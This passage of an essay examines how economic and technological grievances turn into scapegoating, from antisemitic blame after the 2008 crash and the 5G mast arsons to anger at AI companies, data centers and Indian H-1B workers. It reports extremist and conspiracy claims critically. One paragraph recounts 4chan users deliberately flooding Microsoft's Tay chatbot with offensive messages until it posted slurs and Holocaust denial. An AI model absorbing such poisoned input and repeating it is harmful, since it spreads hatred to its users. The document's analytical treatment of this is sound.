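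Among Democrats, 32% gave Jews at least moderate blame, compared with 18.4% of Republicans, and the gap remained after adjusting for education, race, income and other differences. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to blame borrowers, so the gap did not arise because Democrats blamed everybody more. Readers objected that borrowers were a poor comparison. Conservative commentators had blamed the crash on loans to Black and Hispanic families, so some Republicans who blamed borrowers may have been expressing a different prejudice. Holbo (2009), in *Adventures in Anti-Semitic Implicature*, found the overall number weirdly high and admitted not knowing what to make of it.

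### What Madoff's religion changed

The researchers gave more weight to their experiment than to the percentages. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three versions of a paragraph about the Madoff scandal, which differed by a few words. The first described an "American investor" who gave to "educational charities," the second a "Jewish-American investor," and the third an American investor who gave to "Jewish educational charities." Participants then answered a question about giving tax breaks to big business to create jobs.

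Opposition to the tax breaks was 10% in the first group, 17% among those who read that Madoff was Jewish, and 14% among those who read about Jewish charities. Jewish respondents answered the same way in all three groups. The wording also did not affect views on federal aid to state governments or tax breaks for the middle class. So mentioning Madoff's religion apparently made some non-Jews less friendly to big business in general.

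Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the blame question, and the unusual sample matters less. But no fourth group read about, for example, a Greek-American investor. Any ethnic label might have made the story more memorable, although the lack of an effect on Jewish respondents suggests otherwise. A reader asked whether people had seen the blame question before the Madoff paragraph, which could have led them to associate Jews with bankers, and the researchers did not answer this in their reply. Opposing tax breaks for large companies is also an ordinary political opinion. The experiment shows that prejudice added a few supporters to that position, but not why the original 10% held it.

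Malhotra and Margalit advised journalists to leave out religion and ethnicity when they are irrelevant to the story. That is sensible, but Madoff was an awkward example because he found many of his victims through Jewish charities and social circles. A reporter who left this out could not have explained how the fraud worked.

A 2009 survey by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, was less alarming. It found that 12% of Americans held antisemitic views, which Ynetnews' *Poll* reported as equal to the lowest level in 45 years. Both results could be right, because the ADL counts people as antisemitic only if they agree with most of a list of stereotypes. A person could blame Jews for the crash and still fall below that threshold.

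In Europe, the ADL asked 3,500 people in seven countries how much they blamed "Jews in the financial industry," a phrase with the ambiguity that Malhotra and Margalit had tried to avoid. According to Ynetnews' *Survey*, 31% blamed them. But 40% thought Jews had too much power in business, and JTA's *ADL* (2009) reports that general attitudes had hardly changed since 2007 in six of the countries and had improved markedly in Britain. So in the first months of the crisis, people who already believed in Jewish financial power seem to have blamed it for the crisis, but few others seem to have come to believe in it.

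That may have changed as the slump continued. JTA's *Survey shows slight rise in American anti-Semitism* (2011) reports that by October 2011, 19% of Americans agreed that Jews had too much influence on Wall Street, up five percentage points in two years. According to The Week's *Is the recession making America anti-Semitic?*, the ADL's director, Abraham Foxman, thought the downturn had revived old biases. The overall share of Americans with antisemitic views rose to 15%, but it had been the same in 2005 and 2007, before the crash.

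### Occupy Wall Street

The ADL's interviewers made their calls between October 13 and 23, according to Ynetnews, about a month after protesters set up camp in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street. Occupy Wall Street objected that the government had rescued the banks while millions of people lost their homes, and that the richest 1% had too much political influence. Similar camps soon appeared in hundreds of cities, and anyone could walk in with a sign.

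One man stood in the park for days with a sign that told people to search online for "Wall St. Jews" and supposed Jewish control of the Federal Reserve. Other protesters argued with him and held up signs beside him to show that he did not speak for them. In Los Angeles, Patricia McAllister, a substitute teacher, told an interviewer that "Zionist Jews" ran the big banks and the Federal Reserve and should be run out of the country. The school district dismissed her. Her remark fails all three tests for structural criticism, and her remedy would not have changed the banks.

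Jews were also among the protesters. On October 7, the eve of Yom Kippur, the activist Daniel Sieradski organized a service across the street from the park, and hundreds of people attended. Some of them later built inside the camp a sukkah, the temporary shelter for the harvest festival.

The Emergency Committee for Israel, a conservative group whose board included the magazine editor William Kristol, released a video that autumn called "Hate at Occupy Wall Street." The group set clips of the man with the sign and a few others alongside footage of Democratic leaders praising the protests, and called on those leaders to condemn the hatred. The clips were genuine, but viewers could not tell from them how many antisemites were in the camp, and the video left out the people who argued back.

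The ADL concluded that antisemitic remarks had occurred at the protests but did not represent the movement, and it urged organizers and participants to condemn them. In November, a group of Jewish politicians, union leaders and heads of organizations accused the movement's opponents of the old trick of finding a few unrepresentative people in a crowd and treating them as typical of the movement. The columnist Richard Cohen went to the park to look for antisemites and reported in *The Washington Post* that he had found none.

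A single visit is weak evidence, and the man with the sign did exist, but the opponents' own material supports the accusation that they exaggerated. Reporters and hostile camera crews filmed the camps for weeks, and the same handful of people kept appearing. This is capture in the first degree, in which outsiders borrow a grievance. The assemblies never adopted a demand or a statement against Jews. The increase in the ADL's Wall Street figure is not good evidence against Occupy either, because the survey compared October 2011 with 2009, and most of the change could have come before the camps began.

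But Occupy's openness also meant that nobody had the authority to answer the video on behalf of everyone, so the video's makers could always claim that the movement had failed to disown the man with the sign.

### The disputes over 5G

By early 2020, mobile phone companies in Britain were installing 5G, the fifth generation of their networks, and people already had several sound reasons to argue about it. The largest supplier of equipment was Huawei, a Chinese company that critics feared would have to help the Chinese state spy on other countries or disrupt their networks. In January the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the network and limited it to 35% of the rest. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament rebelled against the government because they wanted Huawei excluded altogether. People also worried more broadly about how much more data companies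 could collect once cars, cameras and household appliances were all connected.

Residents' third complaint was that they had little say over masts near their homes. Under national planning policy in England, councils were not supposed to question whether a network was needed or set health limits stricter than the international guidelines. Many masts did not need a full planning application. In the United States, a 1996 law stopped local governments from refusing a mast because of its radio emissions if these met federal standards. In 2018, federal regulators limited how long cities could take to decide on applications for small 5G antennas and how much they could charge.

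In January 2020 a Belgian newspaper, *Het Laatste Nieuws*, printed a family doctor's suggestion that 5G might be connected with the outbreak in Wuhan, where 5G networks had recently opened. The paper withdrew the article within hours, but campaigners against 5G were already sharing it. Some claimed that the signals weakened people's immune systems, and others that the pandemic was a cover story for radiation sickness. Radio waves can't carry a virus, and at these frequencies they don't have enough energy to break chemical bonds. Covid-19 also spread rapidly in Iran, which had almost no 5G. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had measured emissions near 16 5G masts in ten cities, and its highest reading was about 1.5% of the international limit.

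The fires began in early April, less than two weeks into Britain's first lockdown. Arsonists attacked about 20 masts over the Easter weekend, including one that served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. By early May, the industry association Mobile UK had counted 77. Many of the masts carried only older services. People also threatened and abused engineers in the street, including some who were laying broadband cables unrelated to 5G.

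This violence does not fit neatly into the three degrees of capture. The arsonists attacked equipment, and the engineers were targets because of their work, not their ancestry. Most versions of the myth blamed Bill Gates, telecom companies or a nameless elite, but some were antisemitic. David Icke, the myth's best-known British promoter, had relied on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* in books he published in the 1990s. People who came to him worried about a mast could find claims about the Rothschilds within a few clicks, much as Griffin's readers had found such claims a few chapters after his discussion of bank bailouts.

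### Anger, belief and arson

The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain for *Pylons ablaze* (2020). They asked how strongly people believed that 5G was linked to Covid-19, how angry they felt, whether they thought the attacks on masts were justified, and how willing they would be to do something similar. Stronger believers were angrier, and angrier people were more likely to excuse the violence and to say they might join in. These relationships were strongest among people who scored high on paranoia.

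The study took all its measurements at the same time, so it can't establish whether the belief or the anger came first. People who were already furious about the lockdown may have picked up the 5G story as a target for their anger. Saying on a questionnaire that one might damage a mast is also very different from doing it. The study is more useful for suggesting that belief alone matters less than belief combined with anger, which could help explain why millions of people heard the story but perhaps only a few dozen set fires.

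Ofcom sanctioned a community radio station in Sussex that had broadcast the story in February, and the television channel London Live for an interview with Icke in April. It also issued guidance to ITV after a presenter defended people's right to ask about a link between 5G and Covid-19. YouTube banned videos that connected the two after a livestreamed interview with Icke on April 6. In May, YouTube and Facebook removed Icke's own pages. WhatsApp let users pass on a frequently forwarded message to only one chat, down from five, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%.

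The fires became much rarer after the spring. The new rules probably helped, but the lockdown was also easing, the story was no longer news and police were arresting people. A court in Liverpool jailed one man for three years in June for burning a mast. The available evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. The bans also helped the company behind the April interview, which used them to appeal for money and raised more than $1 million for its own video platform.

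People who mocked the story may have spread it almost as effectively as those who believed it. *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* (Ahmed et al., 2020) examined a sample of 233 tweets from the week when the first masts burned. About 35% endorsed the link between 5G and COVID-19, while 32% denounced or ridiculed it but still exposed followers to it.

The people with the best-founded complaint got most of what they wanted through ordinary politics. In July 2020, after new American sanctions made Huawei's equipment harder to trust, the British government banned companies from buying it for 5G from the end of the year and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The arsonists changed nothing about surveillance or planning, and in 2021 the planning debate in England was about making taller masts easier to build.

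### The Great Reset

Another pandemic myth grew out of a real program, the Great Reset, which the World Economic Forum launched in June 2020. The Forum is a Swiss foundation that large companies pay to join, and it hosts an annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, proposed using the recovery from the pandemic to make capitalism greener and fairer. Critics could fairly ask why a club of corporations should help governments plan a recovery and who would hold the Forum to its promises.

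Believers in the myth went much further. They usually claimed that the Forum's members had planned or exploited the pandemic to abolish private property and control everyone. They quoted the line "You'll own nothing, and you'll be happy" from a 2016 Forum video. The video drew on an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, who had described a possible future and explained that she was not recommending it. Antisemites linked the myth to older conspiracy theories about Jews by falsely claiming that Schwab's mother was a Rothschild.

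In an essay for *The Intercept* that December, Naomi Klein, the Canadian author of several books against corporate power, described the Great Reset as largely a new label for what the World Economic Forum had been promoting for years. She complained that the conspiracy story had made sensible criticism of it harder. Anyone who questioned the Forum's influence now risked being mistaken for someone who believed it had invented the virus.

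### Do conspiracy theorists fill a gap that reformers leave?

Klein developed the argument in *Doppelganger* (2023). The book starts from her irritation that people kept confusing her with Naomi Wolf, a feminist writer who had become a prominent opponent of vaccines. In 2021 Wolf warned that vaccine passport apps would let governments track people everywhere and cut them off from society. She was wrong about the apps, but Klein noticed that phones already did much of what Wolf described, and that people on the left who had once said so were now laughing at Wolf.

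Klein's explanation is that influencers look for subjects that many people care about and that their opponents have dropped. She listened to hours of broadcasts by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and heard him take up complaints about technology and drug companies that she had expected to hear from her own side. She writes that conspiracy theorists "get the facts wrong but often get the feelings right." She also recalls the phrase "the socialism of fools" and argues that conspiracy stories protect the powerful by directing anger elsewhere.

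This explains Wolf's audience persuasively but works less well as a general rule, because reformers had not neglected most of these subjects. European privacy law had come into force in 2018, and academics and campaigners were disputing the design of Britain's contact-tracing app while the masts were burning. Parliament was arguing about Huawei three weeks before the first fire. After the crash of 2008, the power of banks was the main subject of Occupy and a major concern of Congress, which passed the Dodd-Frank reforms in 2010. Yet the belief that Jews controlled Wall Street became more common between 2009 and 2011. Attac's experience was the opposite of what the rule predicts, since neo-Nazis were drawn to its rally by the popular cause it had taken up.

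Klein could reply that reformers still neglect people if they take up a subject but fail to get results. Hardly any senior American bankers went to prison after 2008, for example. But if every failure counts as neglect, her argument could explain almost any conspiracy theory. Her evidence also comes from following a few influencers closely. A fairer test would list the subjects those influencers raised and check how many of them reformers had abandoned.

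A narrower version of the claim fits the 5G case better. Residents who worried about masts could more easily find someone to discuss surveillance with than an official who was allowed to consider their objection. If a mast met the international guidelines, a council in England could not refuse it on the grounds that residents feared for their health, however many objected. If such refusals to listen led people to Icke, attacks should have been more common where masts had gone up despite local protests. Comparing the arson reports with planning records would show whether they were.

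## Who is blamed for AI, 2023 to 2026

Data centers have replaced phone masts as the buildings that neighbors most often fight over, and many more people oppose data centers than opposed masts. In 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area (The Soufan Center, *A Year of Monitoring*, 2026). That summer New York became the first state to halt construction of the largest data centers.

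People are also uneasy about AI itself. In Stanford University's annual AI Index, 64% of Americans said AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% of people in all the countries surveyed, and nearly two thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). Among experts, 73% expected AI to be good for jobs in the long run, compared with 23% of the public (The New Republic, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*). In a March 2026 Gallup survey of Generation Z, the share who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%.

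These polls measure how people feel about AI, not whom they blame for it. A survey could measure blame directly by asking a question like the one Malhotra and Margalit asked after the 2008 crash, with several groups listed for comparison, but no survey about AI seems to have done this. The available evidence comes from researchers who read extremist websites, collect social media posts or run experiments on older kinds of automation.

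### Far-right users and AI "censorship"

The clearest evidence of scapegoating comes from people who were already antisemitic. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes a project that monitored far-right discussions of AI between April and July 2023, mainly on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, the social network Gab, and publications such as the neo-Nazi site *The Daily Stormer*. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research network, published the results. The researchers found that many users accused Jews of censoring and monopolizing AI.

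The complaint about censorship started with chatbots refusing requests for hateful or illegal material, as their developers had trained them to do. Far-right users took the refusals as proof that somebody was censoring true answers. Their favorite example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because it was posting slurs and Holocaust denial. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and 4chan users had deliberately flooded it with offensive ones. The far right nevertheless concluded that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless someone prevents it.

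No chatbot output could disprove this belief. If a chatbot produces hatred, believers can say it has shown its true nature, and if it refuses, they can say Jews have tampered with it.

A few companies decide what the most popular chatbots will discuss, and it is reasonable to complain about that. A critic could ask them to publish their rules or let outsiders test how the models respond to different political opinions. The users Koblentz-Stenzler describes instead turned the worry about monopoly into a scapegoating narrative about a group they already hated.

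It is harder to say how common the borrowing is. Koblentz-Stenzler gives examples but no count of posts or users, and "many" users of *The Daily Stormer* could be a few hundred people. The researchers chose these sites because extremists use them, so the results don't show how many other people believe the story. They also stopped collecting data in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. There appears to be no count since then, so nobody can tell whether blaming Jews for AI has become more common or people just talk about AI more. To find out, researchers would need to sample the same sites and a mainstream platform in the same way every year, and report the share of posts about AI on each that blame Jews.

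The GNET article *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) also relies on selected examples. It distinguishes between people whose main aim is to destroy technology and existing extremist movements that use hostility to technology as one argument among several. The existing movements are more likely to already have a scapegoat. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano has found anti-technology ideas among anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. In an analysis for ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, Lubrano explains that eco-fascists want to restore what they see as a natural bond between a people and its land, and that they blame technology for weakening it. Someone who believes in such a bond can easily come to see minorities as part of the damage.

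Most critics of AI have no connection to these movements. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern, and warns that confusing them with violent extremism would damage democratic debate.

### What opponents of data centers complain about

If the wider opposition had adopted a scapegoat, which would be the second degree of capture, that scapegoat should appear in what opponents of data centers write online. The Soufan Center, a security research organization in New York, collected such posts from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly from X and Reddit, both through automated searches and by hand.

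People complained mainly about electricity and water. Concerns about electricity included the strain on the grid, the effect on household bills and who should pay for new power lines. Concerns about water were over how much data centers use and whether they pollute it. People complained less often about zoning decisions, forced sales of property and noise, and some mentioned jobs or surveillance.

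The number of posts rose sharply in April 2026 and stayed high. Particular stories caused most of the peaks. In May, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez visited people in Georgia who claimed that construction of a Meta data center had contaminated their water, and she later took a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing. Other widely shared stories were about a Kentucky farming family that turned down $26 million for part of its land, and a Georgia family that faced the forced sale of its home to make way for a power line that would supply 70% to 80% of its power to data centers.

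Almost all of this criticism of data centers is about conduct. A laboratory can test the water and a regulator can publish the terms on which a utility supplies a data center, and either might show that a complaint is mistaken. None of the main themes the Soufan Center describes involved blaming an ethnic or religious group. On this evidence, the opposition to data centers has not adopted a scapegoat.

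The evidence has a large gap, though, because the center searched for discussion of data centers rather than AI in general. A post blaming Jews for a chatbot's refusals, or Indian engineers for layoffs, would have appeared only if it also mentioned data centers. Keyword searches also miss images, coded phrases and deliberate misspellings, all of which antisemites use. The center noticed people using memes and misspellings to get threats past moderators. It was looking for complaints and threats and published no count of scapegoating posts, so a small number could have gone unreported among posts about electricity bills. People who post on X and Reddit also don't represent everyone who goes to a planning meeting.

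Threats made up a small fraction of the posts. Over the year the center identified hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Most of the direct threats targeted buildings and equipment, while a small minority named council members, planning commissions or companies. Many others were vague, such as a picture of a fire or a guillotine under an announcement of a new data center.

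### AI populism and the meaning of "elite"

AI populism, the view of AI as an elite political project to be resisted, is broader than opposition to data centers. Jasmine Sun's essay *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), which defined the term, describes people who believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public in order to cut jobs and watch the population. They hold this view largely regardless of whether they find chatbots useful. AI Now's argument about the unaccountable power of AI companies is a more scholarly version of the same attitude.

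By Sun's definition, an AI populist objects to billionaires for what they own and what they are doing with it, so AI populism is not inherently a scapegoating narrative. But an AI populist who never says which elite is responsible lets others choose whom to blame, as the Populists' Omaha platform did.

In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, the columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2026) expects AI to change whom populists blame. He suggests that when populists talk about "them," they may come to mean "an ever-smaller group of people." He cites one poll in which 66% of American voters feared AI and another in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. He points out that Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right now sound alike on AI, although their supporters fight about immigration. He also wonders what Nigel Farage, the British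 anti-immigration politician, will do if voters start to worry more about AI than about immigrants.

If Wooldridge is right, some anger could move from a vulnerable minority to people who do hold power, which is the opposite of capture by a scapegoating narrative. But cabal myths also blame a small group. A story about a dozen executives who run everything differs from one about a dozen Jews who run everything mainly in how it explains their rise to power. Wooldridge's polls don't show whether anger has shifted, because people can become more afraid of AI without becoming less hostile to immigrants, and many may be angry about both.

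### The attacks on Sam Altman's home and on local officials

In April 2026 attackers targeted the homes of people connected with AI three times in less than a week. On April 7 someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data center, while his eight-year-old son was there. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers." On April 10 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Two days later someone in a car fired at the same house, and police arrested two people in their twenties. Nobody was hurt in the attacks.

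In the firebombing case, federal prosecutors allege that the 20-year-old suspect meant to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the suspect was carrying a document that set out his beliefs about AI and named other AI executives. The motive for the shooting two days later is less clear, and the people in the car may not have been targeting Altman.

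The firebombing suspect had apparently written online that AI would cause human extinction. In passages that Sun quotes, he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with children's lives, and told readers that "these people are almost nothing like you." The last remark is about what sort of people the executives are, and propagandists have said much the same about Jews. But the published passages do not mention anyone's ancestry. His main accusation was about what the executives were building, and he seems to have chosen the people on his list for their jobs.

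One way to tell hatred of an individual from blame of a group is to ask what would happen if the individual resigned. Someone who hated Altman for OpenAI's decisions would either lose interest in him or turn on his successor, whoever that was, while someone who blamed a particular ethnic or religious group for AI would want to know the successor's origins. From what is public, the firebombing came from hatred of Altman as an individual, so it is not evidence that blame for AI has moved to such a group. It was still a crime, and it would not have worked as a remedy, because OpenAI would have appointed a new chief executive and carried on.

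The same is true of the threats against local officials. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, announced that she was resigning because of death threats during a dispute over a data center. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes other officials who have received threats, and residents arrested at public meetings. An arrest at a meeting may mean only that someone refused to stop talking. The officials, like the engineers abused over 5G, became targets because of their work.

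Approval of the violence is harder to assess. Sun and The New Republic both noticed that many Instagram users were pleased about the attacks. But comment threads attract people with strong feelings, and commenting is easy, so the comments are poor evidence of public opinion. A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which GNET quotes, found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. In statistics, "robust" usually means that a relationship holds when tested in different ways, not that it is strong. The association also does not show that fear of technology makes people support violence, since someone who distrusts every institution might both fear AI and approve of violence. Jolley and Paterson's survey about 5G did not settle the question of cause either.

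*Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that support for political violence in the United States declined in mid-2026, based on surveys conducted since 2022. If so, worry about AI was not enough to raise support for violence nationwide, though it could still have affected a few people who were close to acting.

Most opponents of data centers have had more success with ordinary politics. Voters in a town of 12,000 near St. Louis removed every council incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data center. Wooldridge reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

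### Do people blame immigrants for automation?

Everything so far concerns people who know they are angry about AI. Someone who loses work to a machine may not realize it and may blame another group instead.

AI could make it easier to blame the wrong people. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes an "accountability gap" that arises when decisions made with AI harm people and no one is clearly responsible. It treats this gap as the main difference between grievances about AI and those about earlier technology. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know whether a manager, a software company or a statistical pattern was to blame.

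A similar gap may explain why politicians have attacked foreign competition more than machines. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc start from evidence that technology has displaced more workers than offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. But populist leaders attack offshoring far more often. Baccini and his co-authors argue that voters can see a foreign group gaining from offshoring, while automation has no such obvious winner.

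In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), the psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz looked for a direct connection between automation and hostility to immigrants across 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, dating from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers tended to have more negative views of immigrants. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for other worries about work, such as inflation and companies sending jobs overseas.

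Four more studies examined why. People who worried about automation were more likely to see immigrants as competitors for money and public services, and as a threat to the country's values. They also supported restrictive immigration policies more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the final study, an experiment in which participants imagined a company that had to cut costs and decided what percentage of each kind of worker it should lay off. Some read that the company was restructuring its departments, and others read that it was adopting technology to do some of its staff's existing tasks. Those who read about automation chose to lay off a larger percentage of the immigrants.

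The experiment shows that mentioning automation can change how people treat immigrants, at least in a hypothetical choice. It shows misplaced blame less clearly, because participants did not have to think that immigrants had caused the layoffs. They may have assumed that immigrants held the jobs a machine could most easily do, or protected native workers because they expected jobs to become scarce. In either case, they would be discriminating against immigrants without blaming them for the layoffs, which is closer to the competition for work that realistic conflict theory describes than to Glick's scapegoating.

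The 2016 American National Election Studies survey provides better evidence of misplaced blame. Only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Yet people in occupations that experts thought easier to automate were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. Differences in education, income, party, attitudes to other ethnic groups and the number of local immigrants did not explain this. The pattern also held among people whose work faces little competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. This suggests that some of them were blaming foreigners for insecurity that came from elsewhere.

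Even so, respondents took the survey only once, and it used experts' predictions about respondents' jobs rather than actual job losses. People in high-risk occupations may differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

Research on attitudes to trade suggests that a story blaming a foreign group for AI could spread even among people who still have their jobs. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz found that relatively few Americans thought globalization had directly affected their own families, while many were convinced that it had badly hurt everyone else. In an article for Brookings (2016), they suggested that this impression came largely from campaign speeches and from news coverage, which focused almost entirely on job losses. *US versus Them* (Mansfield and Mutz, 2013) linked opposition to outsourcing more to people's feelings about foreigners than to the risks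 they faced at work.

### Evidence that points the other way

*Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* proposes that machines might also bring people together, because differences between groups of people seem less important when people compare themselves with robots. The University of Alberta's *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020) describes seven experiments in which awareness of a growing robot workforce tended to improve attitudes between groups. However, when the researchers compared 37 countries, they found that those with the most robots had become more prejudiced over 40 years. They suspect this was because robots put people out of work and politicians blamed immigrants.

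These experiments do not necessarily contradict Gamez-Djokic and Waytz. People may feel closer to immigrants when they think of machines as a rival to all humans, but not when they have to choose who will lose a job. If so, AI would increase hostility more where employers or governments make groups compete for the remaining jobs.

Explaining the real cause of job losses does not seem to change people's minds. In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people information about the threat of automation. Participants did not change their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a bigger risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Nor did they become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). These results are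 discouraging for anyone who hopes that a fact sheet will prevent scapegoating, though a long campaign might do better, since a few paragraphs of information are a weak treatment compared with years of news coverage.

All of these studies are from before ChatGPT, when few Americans were thinking about automation, so politicians could easily offer another explanation for insecurity. By 2026 many people feared losing their job to technology, and famous leaders of AI companies had publicly predicted mass unemployment. A worker who hears that an AI company wants to automate office work has an obvious party to blame. Misdirected blame could well be less common for AI than it was for factory robots, though nobody has repeated the earlier studies to find out.

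The most recent survey, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), leaves the question open. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford University and at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that supported the research. People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the political system was "rigged." The increase was steepest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay.

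This suggests that compensating workers with money alone might leave much of the anger. But a person who says the system is rigged could mean that AI companies spend too much on lobbying or that a secret group controls the government. The first belief would support a campaign finance law, and the second could lead to a cabal myth. The survey measures how distrust of the system varies, but not which of these beliefs people hold.

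### Indian workers and the H-1B visa

Indians are the clearest recent example of a minority facing hostility over technology jobs. The H-1B is a temporary visa that lets American employers hire foreign specialists, and roughly 70% of the visas go to Indians, many of them software engineers. Critics of the visa have a reasonable complaint, because it ties workers' right to stay in the country to a job, which makes it hard for them to quit or demand better pay, and some employers have used the program to hire people more cheaply. Higher minimum salaries and more freedom to change employers would address this and also help the visa holders.

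In July, an advocacy group called on Dallas residents to sue employers for hiring Indian workers (Mullick, 2026, *Anti-H-1B group urges lawsuits against hiring of Indians*). An American who lost a job to illegal discrimination could properly sue the employer. But a campaign that treats the presence of Indian staff as the offense objects to the workers for being Indian, much as the Workingmen's Party objected to Chinese shoemakers.

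*The Rising Tide of Anti-South Asian Hate in the United States* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) examines posts on X, 4chan, 8chan and Gab about people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other South Asian backgrounds. Online hate speech against South Asians has risen sharply in the US, according to *Anti-South Asian ‘hate speech’ has exploded online in US, report finds* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). South Asian Americans have also experienced racism and harassment at work, as Maqsood describes in *‘Go back to India’ to online threats* (2026). In November, the diaspora organization Indiaspora expressed concern about political efforts to demonize professionals of Indian origin, according to *Targeting H-1B holders poses severe economic risks to US, warns Indiaspora* (Business Standard, 2026).

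The sources do not establish that the backlash against Indians over US technology jobs is displaced anger about AI, although companies have been cutting those jobs while their AI systems write more of the code. Business Today's *Why are Indians facing backlash over US tech jobs?* (2026) connects the backlash with visas and technology hiring, and many Americans were angry about the H-1B long before ChatGPT. Immigration has also become a more bitter subject in general. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis receive few H-1B visas, so competition for software jobs does not easily explain hatred of them. A comparison between places, like the one Doerr and colleagues made between German towns, would be more informative. If anger about AI were behind the hostility toward Indians, the hostility should have grown faster where AI had displaced more technology workers, after allowing for the number of Indian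 residents.

The law is also hard to classify. In September 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Unlike the Chinese Exclusion Act, the fee applies to workers of every nationality, and someone could support it purely to make employers hire locally. It still affects Indians most. Harassment of South Asians comes closer to the third degree of capture than anything that has happened to Jews because of AI, but the grievance behind it may have little to do with AI.

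Evidence about China is thinner still. American politicians regularly present AI as a race against China, but a person can want to win that race without being hostile to Chinese Americans. Some politicians also claim that Chinese money supports the opposition to data centers. No figures appear to exist on whether people who lose work to AI blame Chinese people, or on whether Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies have faced more suspicion as fear of AI has grown.

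## Claims that AI's critics serve hidden interests

In May 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, left a packed public meeting to shouts of "Cowards!" and voted online to let a data center go ahead. The Stratos Project was to cover 40,000 acres near the Great Salt Lake, and residents worried about their water supply. Its lead investor, the Canadian businessman and television personality Kevin O'Leary, gave another explanation for their anger, saying on Fox News that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government.

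Most cabal myths since the 1840s came from people angry at wealth and power. O'Leary, however, was a wealthy investor who claimed there was a cabal among his critics. Some of the bankers' defenders made a similar claim when they accused Brandeis of working for Jacob Schiff.

### O'Leary's accusation and retraction

The supposed cells were a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. Both had criticized Stratos online, but neither led the opposition. According to the nonprofit's communications director, O'Leary claimed that the Chinese Communist Party was sending millions of dollars. For *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Brumfiel (2026) checked the nonprofit's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had taken in each year for a decade.

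O'Leary had called his evidence "irrefutable", according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). But on June 25 he posted a statement that he had "no evidence" that China funded either group or the three people he had named. The groups and their founders sued him and Fox News in July, according to *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their lawyers say he retracted the claim only after they sent him a legal demand. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said he looked forward to examining the groups' funding.

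In September, O'Leary's lawyers argued that no "reasonable viewer" had taken his remarks as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). That argument is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "irrefutable". At least one Utah senator had believed him and apologized in June for passing the claim on.

Taylor Knuth, the third person O'Leary had named, filed a separate suit in October. He had left the nonprofit a month before the first interview and had written only a few posts about Stratos. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports his allegation that job leads disappeared after the broadcasts. Fox News says it corrected the record on every program involved, and a host apologized on air the day after O'Leary's statement.

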